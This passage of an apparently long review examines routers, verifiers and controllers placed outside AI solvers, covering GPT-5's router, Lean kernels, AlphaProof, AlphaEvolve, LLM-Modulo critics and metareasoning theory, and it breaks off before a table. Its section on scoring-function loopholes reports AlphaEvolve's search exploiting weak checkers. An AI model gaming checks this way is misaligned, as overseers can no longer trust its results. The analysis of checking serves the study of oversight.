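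Lu and colleagues suggest giving routers evidence from a partial attempt at the question. SATzilla already did something similar, drawing many of its features from brief searches on the formula. With language models, a partial attempt takes more compute but may reveal difficulties that the wording of the question does not.

Li and colleagues found that a carefully chosen set of models can do better than a larger one. In *When is Routing Meaningful?*, Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026) found that fewer than ten models could supply most of the variety in behavior found in a large pool. They also reworded questions and added typing errors to test whether routers would still make the same choice. Routers that look up similar questions became more accurate with a pool of specialists, but their choices became much less stable. Prompting a language model to choose gave stable results. An unstable router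 is hard to audit because a test on one wording may not predict how it behaves on another.

### Routing by hidden states

Varshney and colleagues gave their router more information about each question. An open-weight language model reads the question, and a small network uses the hidden states from before the model writes anything to estimate each candidate's chance of answering correctly. This model need not be one of the candidates, so the router can choose among closed models whose hidden states are unavailable.

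They compared this router with five that use only the text of the question, on three pools of models:

| Pool | Single best model | Ideal selector | Hidden-state router | Best text router | Gap closed by hidden-state router | Gap closed by best text router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 large models | 65.4% | 89.3% | 76.3% | 73.7% | 45.6% | 34.8% |
| 20 small models | 71.2% | 92.0% | 75.4% | 74.0% | 20.4% | 13.3% |
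| 9 models of mixed size | 82.2% | 89.4% | 83.4% | 83.3% | 17.3% | 15.4% |

The hidden-state router did best in every pool. In the mixed pool, however, it led by only 0.1 points, and four of the five text routers did worse than the single best model. Even in the pool of large models, where the hidden-state router had its strongest result, more than half the gap remained.

Better predictions of correctness don't always produce better choices of solver. In the mixed pool, the hidden-state router predicted whether each model would be right with an average AUROC of 0.882, compared with 0.807 for the best text router, but their routing accuracy was almost the same. A predictor can score well by separating easy questions from hard ones, but this doesn't help a router if the same questions are hard for every model. All nine models were right on 52.5 percent of the questions and all were wrong on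 12.8 percent, so the choice of model mattered on only about a third. A wrapper that predicts correctness well enough to decide when to abstain may therefore still be poor at choosing between solvers.

The router often predicted a model's success best from another model's hidden states. Those of Qwen3.5-122B, for instance, best predicted the success of all 11 large models. In several cases, another model's hidden states predicted a candidate's success better than the candidate's own did. This suggests that the useful signal is mostly about the question, which is consistent with Ashuach and colleagues, who found little privileged knowledge.

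Qwen3.5-122B is also far larger than the networks that Lu and colleagues used to read questions, so its greater capability may explain some of the improvement. But Li and colleagues saw no significant difference when they replaced a 7-billion-parameter model used to read questions with much smaller ones.

The router is also limited by the data it was trained on. When Varshney and colleagues removed all the questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, from the training data, the router's accuracy on that exam was 11.4 points lower than when the data included some of them. When they trained it on science and engineering questions and tested it on the humanities and social sciences, it lost only 0.7 points. A designer who adds a new model to the pool must also run that model on enough questions for the router to learn from the results.

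### OpenAI's GPT-5 router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, it gave hundreds of millions of people a system that combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. OpenAI said at launch that the router considered the type of conversation, the difficulty of the request, the need for tools, and explicit instructions such as a request to think hard. The company kept training the router on records of when users switched models, which answers they preferred and how often answers were correct. It also planned to combine the two models' abilities in a single model soon.

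These training signals mix correctness with user preference. A router can learn from measured correctness which model is likely to be right, but users may also switch models because they dislike waiting or prefer a friendlier tone.

*The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reported the day after the launch that many people were unhappy that OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o, the older default model. This was the loudest complaint, and it had little to do with routing accuracy. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle auto fast and thinking modes*, some users found the router's choices opaque and unreliable, and some suspected OpenAI of steering costly requests to cheaper models. OpenAI responded by letting users choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes.

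On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free and low-cost Go plans to the reasoning model. These users got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected the reasoning model themselves. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept automatic switching.

OpenAI wrote that it rolled back its model router for free users "to maximise choice", in a release note quoted by Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* interpreted the change as cost-cutting. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1 percent to 7 percent, but that fewer people used ChatGPT each day because they preferred quick answers to better ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5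 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* also points to users' unwillingness to wait.

The rollback is weak evidence about whether an outside selector can identify the right solver, because choice, cost and speed are all product reasons. A router could pick the more accurate model every time and still lose users if that model took several minutes to answer. The complaints about unreliable choices are more relevant, but they are anecdotes from users who rarely saw what the other model would have answered.

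OpenAI now chooses the chat model mainly by subscription. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), since October 2026 the Chat tab has used GPT-6 Sol for paying users and GPT-6 Luna for free and Go users. Reasoning levels run from Instant to Extra High, and a separate Pro option uses the larger GPT-6 Astra. One model now covers a range of reasoning that GPT-5 divided between two, which partly achieves the merger OpenAI had planned.

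Automatic selection has also returned in ChatGPT's "dots", agents that keep working on a user's tasks between conversations. Sood (2026), in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter*, reports that dots will choose a model for each task and can switch models partway through, but doesn't say whether a separate router or the agent itself chooses. A router could use an outside record of each model's results, while an agent would need some information about its own competence to decide when to hand work to another model.

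## Can an outside checker catch a solver's mistakes?

Calibration wrappers, controllers and routers all rely on records of how solvers did on earlier problems. A verifier often doesn't need such records, because it checks the answer itself instead of predicting whether it will be right. For example, a program that checks a factorisation by multiplying the two factors works equally well whichever solver produced them. Error checking is therefore the easiest of the three jobs to move outside the solver, if someone can specify exactly what counts as a correct answer.

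Researchers call this arrangement generate-and-check. One component proposes candidates, and another accepts, rejects or scores them.

### What a proof assistant's kernel does

A proof assistant is a program in which people write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check it. Lean, one of the most widely used, has a large community library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains that Lean treats a statement as a *type*, roughly a specification, and a proof as a *term*, an object that must meet the specification. For example, a proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" is a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. Lean's *kernel*, the small part that does the checking, works out the function's type and compares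 it with the statement. If they match, the proof is correct.

Most people build long terms with *tactics* instead of writing them by hand. Tactics are small programs that each carry out one step, such as simplifying an equation or splitting a goal into cases. A tactic may contain a bug, and a language model may choose tactics badly, but the kernel will reject any faulty term that results. The kernel checks only the term against the statement, so the result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof.

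The user still has to trust the kernel, the axioms and the statement. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) presents a Lean statement of a famous theorem about finite groups. It leaves out the proofs of earlier results by allowing an axiom that proves any proposition. That is a reasonable shortcut for writing down a statement, but the same axiom would let the kernel accept a proof that 1 equals 2. Lean also has a placeholder for unfinished proofs, called "sorry". A careful check therefore lists every axiom a proof depends on and confirms that the proof establishes the statement the user asked for. Lean's public leaderboard for hard formalization problems verifies solutions automatically with a tool called comparator, and new problem statements go through a separate review.

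When the solver writes programs instead of proofs, a scoring function takes the kernel's place by running each program and returning a number. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) used one on the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of vectors with entries 0, 1 or 2 in which no three sum to zero (counting 3 as 0). In eight dimensions, the system found a set of 512 vectors, larger than any known before. A checker can take each of the 130,816 pairs in the set, compute the one vector that would complete a forbidden triple, and confirm that it is not in the set. An ordinary computer can do this almost instantly, but it could not search through all the possible sets of that size, which number about 3 to the power 1,600.

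### AlphaGeometry

Many geometry proofs need an extra point that the problem doesn't mention, such as the midpoint of a side. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which splits the work between a *deduction engine* and a small language model. The engine applies fixed rules of geometry and algebra to the known facts until nothing new follows. If it has not reached the conclusion, the language model suggests an extra point and the engine runs again. Besides checking, the engine writes every deductive step.

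Trinh and colleagues trained the language model, which has 151 million parameters, from scratch on synthetic geometry data. They generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, ran the engine on them and traced each conclusion back to the facts it needed. When a proof used a point that wasn't needed to state its conclusion, they kept that point as an example of a useful addition. After removing duplicates, they had 100 million theorems with proofs, and 9 percent of the proofs contained such an addition.

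A fixed search procedure keeps the 512 most promising sequences of added points, for up to 16 rounds. Outside code limits the search, but the model's probabilities determine which sequences it keeps.

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The engine alone solved 14, or 18 with human-written rules for adding points. AlphaGeometry solved 21 when its model had not first trained on proofs made only of the engine's deductions. Trinh and colleagues had expected that which points are good to add would depend on the particular engine, so the model seems to have learned something about what the engine can do.

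AlphaGeometry is about as close as a successful system has come to a solver without a self-concept. Its vocabulary has 757 tokens, and its training data describes points, lines and circles but no computers or people. This narrow focus also limits the problems it can attempt. Its formal language could express only 75 percent of IMO geometry problems, leaving out geometric inequalities, for example.

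Geometry may also need less learning than AlphaGeometry suggests. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) used purely symbolic methods and solved only four fewer of the 30 problems than AlphaGeometry. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) beat AlphaGeometry with hand-written rules for adding points and no neural network. At DeepMind, Chervonyi, Le and Luong (2025) instead adopted the architecture of Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*. With a better engine and search as well, they solved 84 percent of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024.

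### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, looks for proofs in Lean. Its 3-billion-parameter network trained first on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. For the main stage, a language model translated about a million problems in ordinary language into 80 million formal statements, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them. It learned only from attempts that Lean verified, and each tactic earned a reward of −1, which favours short proofs.

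After each tactic, Lean returns either an error or the new list of hypotheses and remaining goals. The network reads this list, suggests further tactics and estimates how many steps the proof still needs. A tree search then picks the tactic a in state s with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · π(a | s) · √N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1).

Here, π is the network's preference for the tactic, N(s) counts visits to the state, and N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried the tactic there. (The full formula adds a temperature setting and lets c grow slowly.) The first term, Q, equals γ^(T − 1), where T is the estimated number of steps left and γ is a number below 1, so Q is larger when T is smaller. The second term favours tactics the search has tried less often.

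The network that proposes AlphaProof's tactics also estimates T, which indicates how the current proof is going. Some self-monitoring therefore happens inside the solver, although error checking happens outside it. During training, an outside controller called the matchmaker sets the search budget. It gives each attempt a basic amount of search, raises that amount up to a cap after failures on the same problem, and prefers problems that AlphaProof solves only some of the time.

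During the search, the system works on several goals separately by using a private axiom to set aside all but one. Because that axiom could prove anything, Hubert and colleagues run each finished proof through the standard version of Lean and check that it depends only on the three axioms Lean's users normally accept.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, and an early AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof took two to three days on each problem it solved, and kept training on variants of that problem as it worked. The kernel that checked its proofs needed no adjustment as the network changed, whereas a calibration wrapper fitted to the original network would have been out of date within hours.

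### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch is the system that found the 512-vector cap set. Its solver is Codey, a frozen language model that Google trained on general text and then on code. The checker is a function called "evaluate", which people write for each problem. It returns a score, and the system discards programs that crash, run too long or give invalid output.

In FunSearch, a database controls the search. It holds several separate populations of programs and usually samples the shorter and higher-scoring ones. It puts two of them in a prompt, ordered by score, and Codey writes the next version. Periodically, the database deletes the worse half of the populations and restarts them with programs from the surviving half. Over about a million samples, Codey never has to judge a program, remember an attempt or decide when to stop. FunSearch separates the solver from these tasks more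 completely than the other systems do. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had no reason to test whether Codey has a self-concept.

FunSearch's successor, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), gives the solver more feedback. It uses two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro, to edit whole files of code. The prompts can include the scores and output of earlier programs, and the models can suggest changes to their own instructions. Better models and richer prompts cut the number of samples from millions to thousands. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75 percent of the time and improved on it about 20 percent. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's method in that setting in 56 years.

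One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to speed up the training of the models it runs on. The solver can do this without a model of itself, because it can improve the matrix-multiplication code without representing which models it will help train. The checker only needs to test and time that code.

### The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in 1995. Dozens of agents running a general-purpose Claude model wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. One researcher gave occasional instructions about what to prioritise.

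The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform built by researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) and their collaborators. Prove2Me kept a graph of the theorems and their dependencies, an outside record that replaced the agents' unreliable memory of their progress. The agents still chose what to prove next, using the graph.

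The finished proof uses Lean's three standard axioms and has no unproved placeholders, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. Comparator confirmed that the final statement matches the one in Mathlib. These checks establish the theorem even if nobody reads the 13 million lines. If an agent had defined an intermediate concept wrongly, later mathematicians might have trouble reusing it, but the kernel would still have accepted the final theorem only if it followed.

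Some theorems have statements that are harder to compare, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement van Doorn wrote in Lean. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, somewhat as primes are of whole numbers. According to Scientific American, the human proof takes up 10,000 to 15,000 pages across hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. A contributor to a discussion in the Lean community's Zulip chat archive (2024) proposed translating that proof into Lean as a standard challenge for AI, and thought it was hopeless to ask people to do it because the proof is so long.

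A computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups requires more trust than one of Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement is much longer. A reader can check in a minute that the formal statement about aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ means what it should. The statement of the classification has to define several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, and a mistake in any of these definitions would change the theorem.

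The Fermat proof is not evidence that a solver can do such work without a self-model, because the agents were general-purpose Claude models, which nobody designed to be ignorant of themselves. Anthropic captions excerpts of the reasoning "as it realizes what it has just accomplished", though this is an interpretation. Lean would have accepted the same lines from a solver with no self-concept, so its acceptance of the proof doesn't indicate whether the solver had one.

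### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement it receives, so it cannot catch a mistake in translating the original problem into that statement. Before the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof's translator correctly translated 60 percent of 50 representative IMO problems on its first attempt, but only 33 percent of those in combinatorics. At the contest, experts translated the problems by hand. Mistranslations did little harm in training because AlphaProof could still practise on the resulting problems, but a user who wants an answer to the original question may get a valid proof of a different statement.

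Faulty translations may also be easier to prove than faithful ones. Suppose 60 of 100 translations are faithful and the solver proves 20 of those 60. If it also proves 20 of the 40 faulty ones, perhaps because a missing condition made them trivial, then half of the proofs the kernel correctly accepts are proofs of the wrong statement.

A checker can pass work that doesn't fully match the original problem. AlphaGeometry produced a mild example with a 2004 IMO problem, which asked contestants to show that a certain point lies between B and C. AlphaGeometry identified a premise that its proof never used, which gave a more general theorem, but that theorem places the point only somewhere on the line through B and C. The same thing can happen outside mathematics. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-5 converted written plans into formal models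 for an automatic checker. The results were right about 96 percent of the time, but some models passed the check without fully reflecting the plan's meaning.

It therefore matters who writes the formal statement. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), researchers give AxiomProver, a system from the start-up Axiom Math, a problem in ordinary language, and the model both translates it into Lean and proves it. This is convenient, but it means the solver writes the statement its proof is checked against. A person or a separate system should at least review the translation, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

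### Loopholes in scoring functions

Many scoring functions also test only a sample of what they are meant to guarantee. Suppose a problem requires a function that is never negative between 0 and 1, and the checker evaluates it at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on. The function cos(2000πx) equals 1 at every one of these points and −1 halfway between them, so it passes the test even though it is negative on half the interval.

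Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, ran into this kind of loophole, which they call a "cheating phenomenon", when they tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Sometimes the checker tested a condition meant for a whole function only at separate points, and sometimes it relied on a cheap, unreliable language model. The search found these weaknesses without understanding that it was cheating, because it kept whatever scored well, much as the selection processes in the debate over Byrnes's oracle keep whatever survives.

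A stricter checker can sometimes follow a loose one. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search finite versions of space for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. In three dimensions, it found a promising construction. Deep Think, another Google system, derived a formula for the set's size and wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical language. The researchers compared the formula with actual counts for several primes, and AlphaProof then turned the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to test, so the mathematicians had to check the proof by hand.

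### How false acceptances add up

Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and a fraction f of wrong ones. If a fraction p of the solver's candidates are right, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + f(1 − p)).

With f at 1 percent and half the candidates right, this comes to 0.5 / 0.505, or 99 percent. If only 1 percent of the candidates are right, it is 0.01 / 0.0199, or about 50 percent. The checker is the same in both cases, but the harder problems produce many more wrong candidates for each right one.

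| Candidates that are right | Accepted answers that are right, f = 1% | Accepted answers that are right, f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 91.7% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 50.3% | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 90.9% |

Generate-and-check systems often work near the bottom of this table, since they generate thousands of candidates because most of them fail. If the solver can't produce a right answer, a checker with a 1 percent error rate will still accept a wrong one after 100 tries on average, and has a 95 percent chance of accepting one within 300.

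A second checker helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Two independent checks that each pass 1 percent of wrong answers together pass 0.01 percent, which is the difference between the middle column and the right-hand one. Two language models with similar training may well accept the same wrong answers, in which case the second check adds little. Search can also raise f, the share of wrong answers that pass. It may be 1 percent when measured on ordinary wrong answers, but a system like AlphaEvolve keeps the candidates that score well and produces variations on them, so answers that exploit one flaw in the checker can soon make up most of what it generates.

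Self-checking can be much worse than any row of the table. In the trivia experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma accepted 68 percent of its own wrong answers. At that rate, if half its answers were right, only 59 percent of those it accepted would be right. Learned verifiers that grade ordinary written proofs, such as the one DeepSeek trained for DeepSeekMath-V2, fall somewhere between Gemma's self-checking and a kernel. A kernel's f is practically zero once the statement and axioms are right.

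### Kambhampati's critics

For many tasks, nobody has an exact test. Novikov and colleagues excluded problems that need manual experiments from AlphaEvolve's scope, and even within that scope the test can be hard to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints that their first specifications had left out.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, propose a way to extend outside checking to planning, where some requirements are exact and others are not. They argue that language models can't plan or verify plans by themselves, but are good at suggesting candidates. In their tests, only about 12 percent of GPT-4's plans could be carried out and reached the goal. When GPT-4 criticised its own answers to graph-colouring problems, the results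 got worse, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them.

Their framework puts the model in a loop with a set of critics. *Hard critics* use a formal model of the domain or a simulator to check requirements such as the order of actions, the timetable and the budget. *Soft critics*, which may be language models, judge style and preference. A controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the loop continues until at least all the hard critics accept the plan. People help build the domain model once and clarify each problem, but take no part in the loop.

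The critics make the system *sound*, meaning that it releases no plan that breaks a hard requirement. Whether it finds a plan depends on the language model. In a standard block-stacking test, adding a checker called VAL and up to 15 rounds of feedback raised GPT-4's success rate from about a third to 82 percent. In a version with misleading names for the same actions and objects, the same setup reached only about 10 percent. VAL worked just as well, but the model rarely produced a valid plan.

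Newer models contradict the claim that language models can't plan. Corrêa (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested them on 360 new planning tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planner solved 234. Gemini did less well when the names in the tasks were meaningless, but it remained competitive. Kambhampati and colleagues had argued that a system that takes the same time over every token cannot be reasoning in a principled way, but reasoning models write more tokens on harder problems, which weakens that argument. The case for outside critics has held up better, because Gemini still failed almost a third of the tasks and Corrêa used a validation tool to find out which.

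Another objection is that a formal model good enough for a hard critic is often good enough for a conventional planner, which needs no language model. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that such planners can be vastly more efficient where they apply, but reply that many real problems don't fit one planner's language and that separate critics are easier to combine. In space missions, for example, several experts and programs check a plan, and each check certifies only that it found no problem.

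The harder problem is the source of the critics' knowledge. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that language models can draft the domain models and experts can correct the drafts. A critic built this way is sound only relative to its model. If nobody has recorded that a museum closes on Mondays, the critic will miss the error in every candidate plan that includes a Monday visit. The soft critics lack even this limited guarantee, so a plan that passes them has only been approved by another language model.

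## Does outside control remove the self-model or only move it?

Outside the solver, a critic needs a model of the task and a controller needs a model of the solver. If every divided system must describe its solver's abilities somewhere, moving metacognition out of the solver may only move the self-model rather than remove it. Whether that matters depends on how much information about the solver the controller needs and what the rest of the system can do with it.

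### The value of a computation

*Rational metareasoning* is a theory of how a system should choose its own computations. Russell and Wefald (1991), in *Principles of metareasoning*, treat a computation as an action that uses resources and can bring a benefit. For example, when a chess player thinks through the opponent's replies, this changes only what the player believes about the board and uses up time on the clock. It is worth doing if the likely improvement in the move outweighs the lost time.

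Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, give a simple formula for a computation c that will be the last one before the system acts. Let U(b) be the expected value of the best available action given the current beliefs b, and let b′ be the beliefs after the computation. The value of the computation is

E[U(b′)] − U(b) − cost(c).

Suppose the current best option is worth 0.6, and another option is equally likely to be worth 0.2 or 0.9. The other option is worth 0.55 on average, so without more computation the system should take the first. Finding out the other option's actual value uses computation valued at 0.05. Half the time the system will find 0.9 and switch, and half the time it will find 0.2 and stay with 0.6. The expected value rises from 0.6 to (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.75, a gain of 0.15, so the computation is worth 0.10 after subtracting the 0.05.

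This calculation assumes that the solver always finds the right value. If its verdict is right only with probability q, the expected value after the computation is 0.4 + 0.35q. This is 0.75 at q = 1, as before, but 0.68 at q = 0.8, where the computation adds only 0.03. Below about 71 percent accuracy, the computation lowers the expected value. A controller therefore can't calculate the value of a computation without information about the solver's competence.

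*Selecting Computations* (2012) notes that Russell and Wefald used an explicit model of what each computation would produce. They applied their method to the board game Othello, with encouraging results.

### Planning several computations ahead

A system that treats every computation as its last may stop too soon. In an example by Callaway and colleagues, an emergency manager runs simulations to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One reassuring simulation may not be enough to call off an evacuation, so the formula gives it no value. A manager who looks only one step ahead will therefore never run it, even though two simulations might be enough.

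The full theory handles this with a *metalevel Markov decision process*. Its states are the system's possible beliefs, and its actions are the available computations, plus stopping to make a decision. A transition function gives the probability that a computation will change one belief into another. The reward is a penalty for each computation and, when the system stops, the expected value of the action it chooses. The value of a computation is the expected gain from running it and continuing optimally, minus the penalties for all computations run.

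The theory requires a model of the solver, the transition function, which describes how the solver's work is likely to change the current answer. The performance profiles of anytime algorithms are a simple version of this function. The function doesn't have to include where the solver runs, who uses it or what would happen if someone switched it off.

Callaway and colleagues showed that a system can learn a good approximation to the ideal policy for choosing computations. Their method estimates the value of a computation from the gain if it were the last one, the gain from having perfect information, and the penalty for running it. In one test, the system could collect up to 29 pieces of noisy evidence before predicting which of two outcomes would occur. The learned policy came within 5.2 percent of the ideal one at every penalty tested, and on average did 20 percent better than a policy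 that looks one step ahead.

### Who controls the controller?

Choosing a computation itself takes computation, so if a controller has to work out whether each step is worthwhile, something should also work out whether the controller's analysis is worthwhile, and so on without end. The higher levels are not necessarily easier. Russell and Subramanian observe in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that deciding how to think about a problem is often harder than solving it.

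Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, show that dividing computation time among problems can be hard even with perfect knowledge of the solver. In their example, a newspaper company has to plan delivery routes in three cities overnight, and it knows exactly how much money each hour of computation would save in each city. With five hours available, the most it can save is 2.5 units of money, by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it should spend all six on the third city and save 4. One more hour changes the whole plan, so the company can't build the best schedule by adding an hour at a time.

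Conitzer and Sandholm prove that dividing time in this way is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Choosing which of several options to investigate is at least as hard, even if each option allows only one test and can be worth only −1, 0 or 1.

These results concern the worst cases. Dividing time is easy if each extra hour always adds less than the one before, but many programs have a setup phase in which nothing improves. It is also easier with thousands of small problems, because a controller can then come close to the best allocation by requiring the same minimum gain per unit of computation on every problem.

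Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, end the regress by making the top level take very little time. They divide the total time into time spent solving, time spent on metareasoning and a small constant for deciding how to split the two. In one of their models, an answer's value after t seconds of solving is 1 − e^(−kt), where k sets how fast the answer improves, and each second of delay subtracts c from the net value. The best time to stop is when the answer's value is rising at the rate c, which gives t = −ln(c/k)/k.

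With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the solver should work for 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. If the problem is more urgent and c doubles, it should work for only 2.23 seconds, for a net value of 0.02. Horvitz and Breese allow 0.01 seconds for calculating the working time. If this calculation took more than about 0.27 seconds in the urgent case, acting at once would have been better, because the delay would outweigh the gain. As with the value of a computation, the controller must know something about the solver, in this case k.

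Russell and Subramanian propose avoiding most of this work while the system is running. They ask which program will do best on a given machine in a given environment, rather than which computation is best at each moment, and call such a program *bounded-optimal*. The designer can look for it in advance, which spreads the effort of the search over every problem the system will ever solve. The scheduler that stopped a route planner after three seconds works this way, since the designer does the analysis once and the scheduler only has to check a clock. But the policy goes out of date when the solver or the problems change.

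A fixed policy also makes the self-model harder to locate. The designer needed a table of the planner's performance to choose three seconds, but could then delete the table without affecting how well the clock controls the planner.

### Must a good regulator contain a model?

In 1970, the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that any good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. If they were right, even the clock would have to be a model of the planner.

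Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, explain why Conant and Ashby's proof falls short of their claim. Conant and Ashby called a regulator a model if it behaves like a simplified version of the system it regulates. Their proof covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. Such a regulator gives the same response whenever the system is in the same state, which makes it a weak kind of model. A regulator that switches pointlessly between two equally good responses may do its job perfectly without being a model in this sense. John Baez and John Wentworth had pointed out this gap in blog posts in 2016 and 2021. Researchers in artificial life have also built many machines that perform tasks without any apparent model.

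Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem that covers every good regulator. They treat the agent and its environment as two machines that change state together, and they label some combinations of states as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good combinations that the pair never leaves once inside. An observer can use this set to assign the agent beliefs. In a given state, the agent "believes" that the environment is in one of the states the set pairs with its own. They prove that these beliefs always change as a reasonable person's would, given the agent's actions and what its sensors detect.

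For example, suppose a solver's memory use grows by at most one gigabyte per second and the computer crashes above four gigabytes. A timer restarts the solver with an empty memory every three seconds. When the timer reads two, an observer can assign it the belief that the solver is using at most two gigabytes. A second later the belief becomes "at most three", as it would for a person who knew the growth rate. In this sense the timer has a model of the solver, though the timer contains only a clock and a number the designer chose.

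By the same theorem, even a doorstop can be interpreted as having a model of its environment, though an emptier one, with a single belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They regard models of this kind as interpretations that an observer chooses, and they don't conclude that designers must build a model first to get a good regulator.

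The theorem also covers agents that regulate themselves, such as an animal keeping its body temperature steady. Even then, the model is of the environment. The theorem therefore doesn't require a solver that keeps its own computation within limits to have a model of itself.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) defines a model by shared information. A regulator contains a model of a world if the shortest program that describes the world is shorter when the regulator is known. The amount saved is the information they share. The regulator doesn't have to contain a copy of the world. A simple thermostat contains a model in this sense, since its rule for switching the heating on and off reflects that heating raises the temperature and that rooms warm up slowly.

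Ruffini judges a regulator by how much simpler it makes the world's output. If Δ is the drop in complexity when the regulator is on, and x is the resulting output, then

P(W, R | x) ≤ C · 2^(M − Δ),

where C is a constant. This limits the probability of any particular explanation of the output, meaning a particular pair of world and regulator. Each bit by which the shared information falls short of Δ halves the limit. Ruffini concludes that when a regulator makes a large difference, it is very unlikely to share little information with the world. If the output was already simple without the regulator, Δ is small and the bound says little.

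That conclusion seems too strong. A switch that turns off a noisy machine replaces a complicated output with a string of zeros, so Δ may be thousands of bits, but the switch contains almost no information about the machine. The bound makes each particular noisy machine improbable, but there are so many possible noisy machines that together they can still be likely. A controller that only cuts off a solver is a switch of this kind, so it can be very effective while containing almost no information about the solver.

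Controllers therefore need very different amounts of information. A controller needs only a clock to keep a solver within a time limit, but it needs a detailed record of the solver's performance to give more time to the problems that will benefit from it. Neither theorem requires the solver to have that information.

### SOFAI

*Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) describes SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI), an architecture with a separate metacognitive module. Researchers at IBM and several universities designed it, inspired by Daniel Kahneman's theory that people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one.

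A fast solver always answers first and gives its level of confidence. The metacognitive module does a quick check and accepts the answer if the confidence is high enough for what is at stake, or if there is no time to do more. Otherwise it estimates more carefully how much better the slow solver's answer would be, and runs the slow solver only if the expected improvement outweighs the resources it is expected to use. This is a value-of-computation rule, and the quick check keeps the module from spending much time on easy decisions.

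The metacognitive module bases its estimates on a stored "model of self". This contains the solvers' past decisions, the rewards those decisions earned, the time and memory each solver used, the resources still available and the expected reward for a task. It also records the resources the module itself has consumed. The module also uses models of the world and of other agents.

Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, tested SOFAI on finding paths through a grid without knowing where the goal or the constraints were. The system lost 4 points for each move and 50 for each broken constraint, and gained 10 for reaching the goal. The fast solver usually picked the move that had led to the highest rewards in the past, and the slow solver weighed the options over many steps. The module relied on whichever was lower, the fast solver's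 stated confidence or the share of its past moves that had broken no constraint.

The table compares the main experiment with a later set of runs on a faster computer. In both, the fast solver made a quarter of its moves at random, and each figure is an average over 5,000 paths on ten grids.

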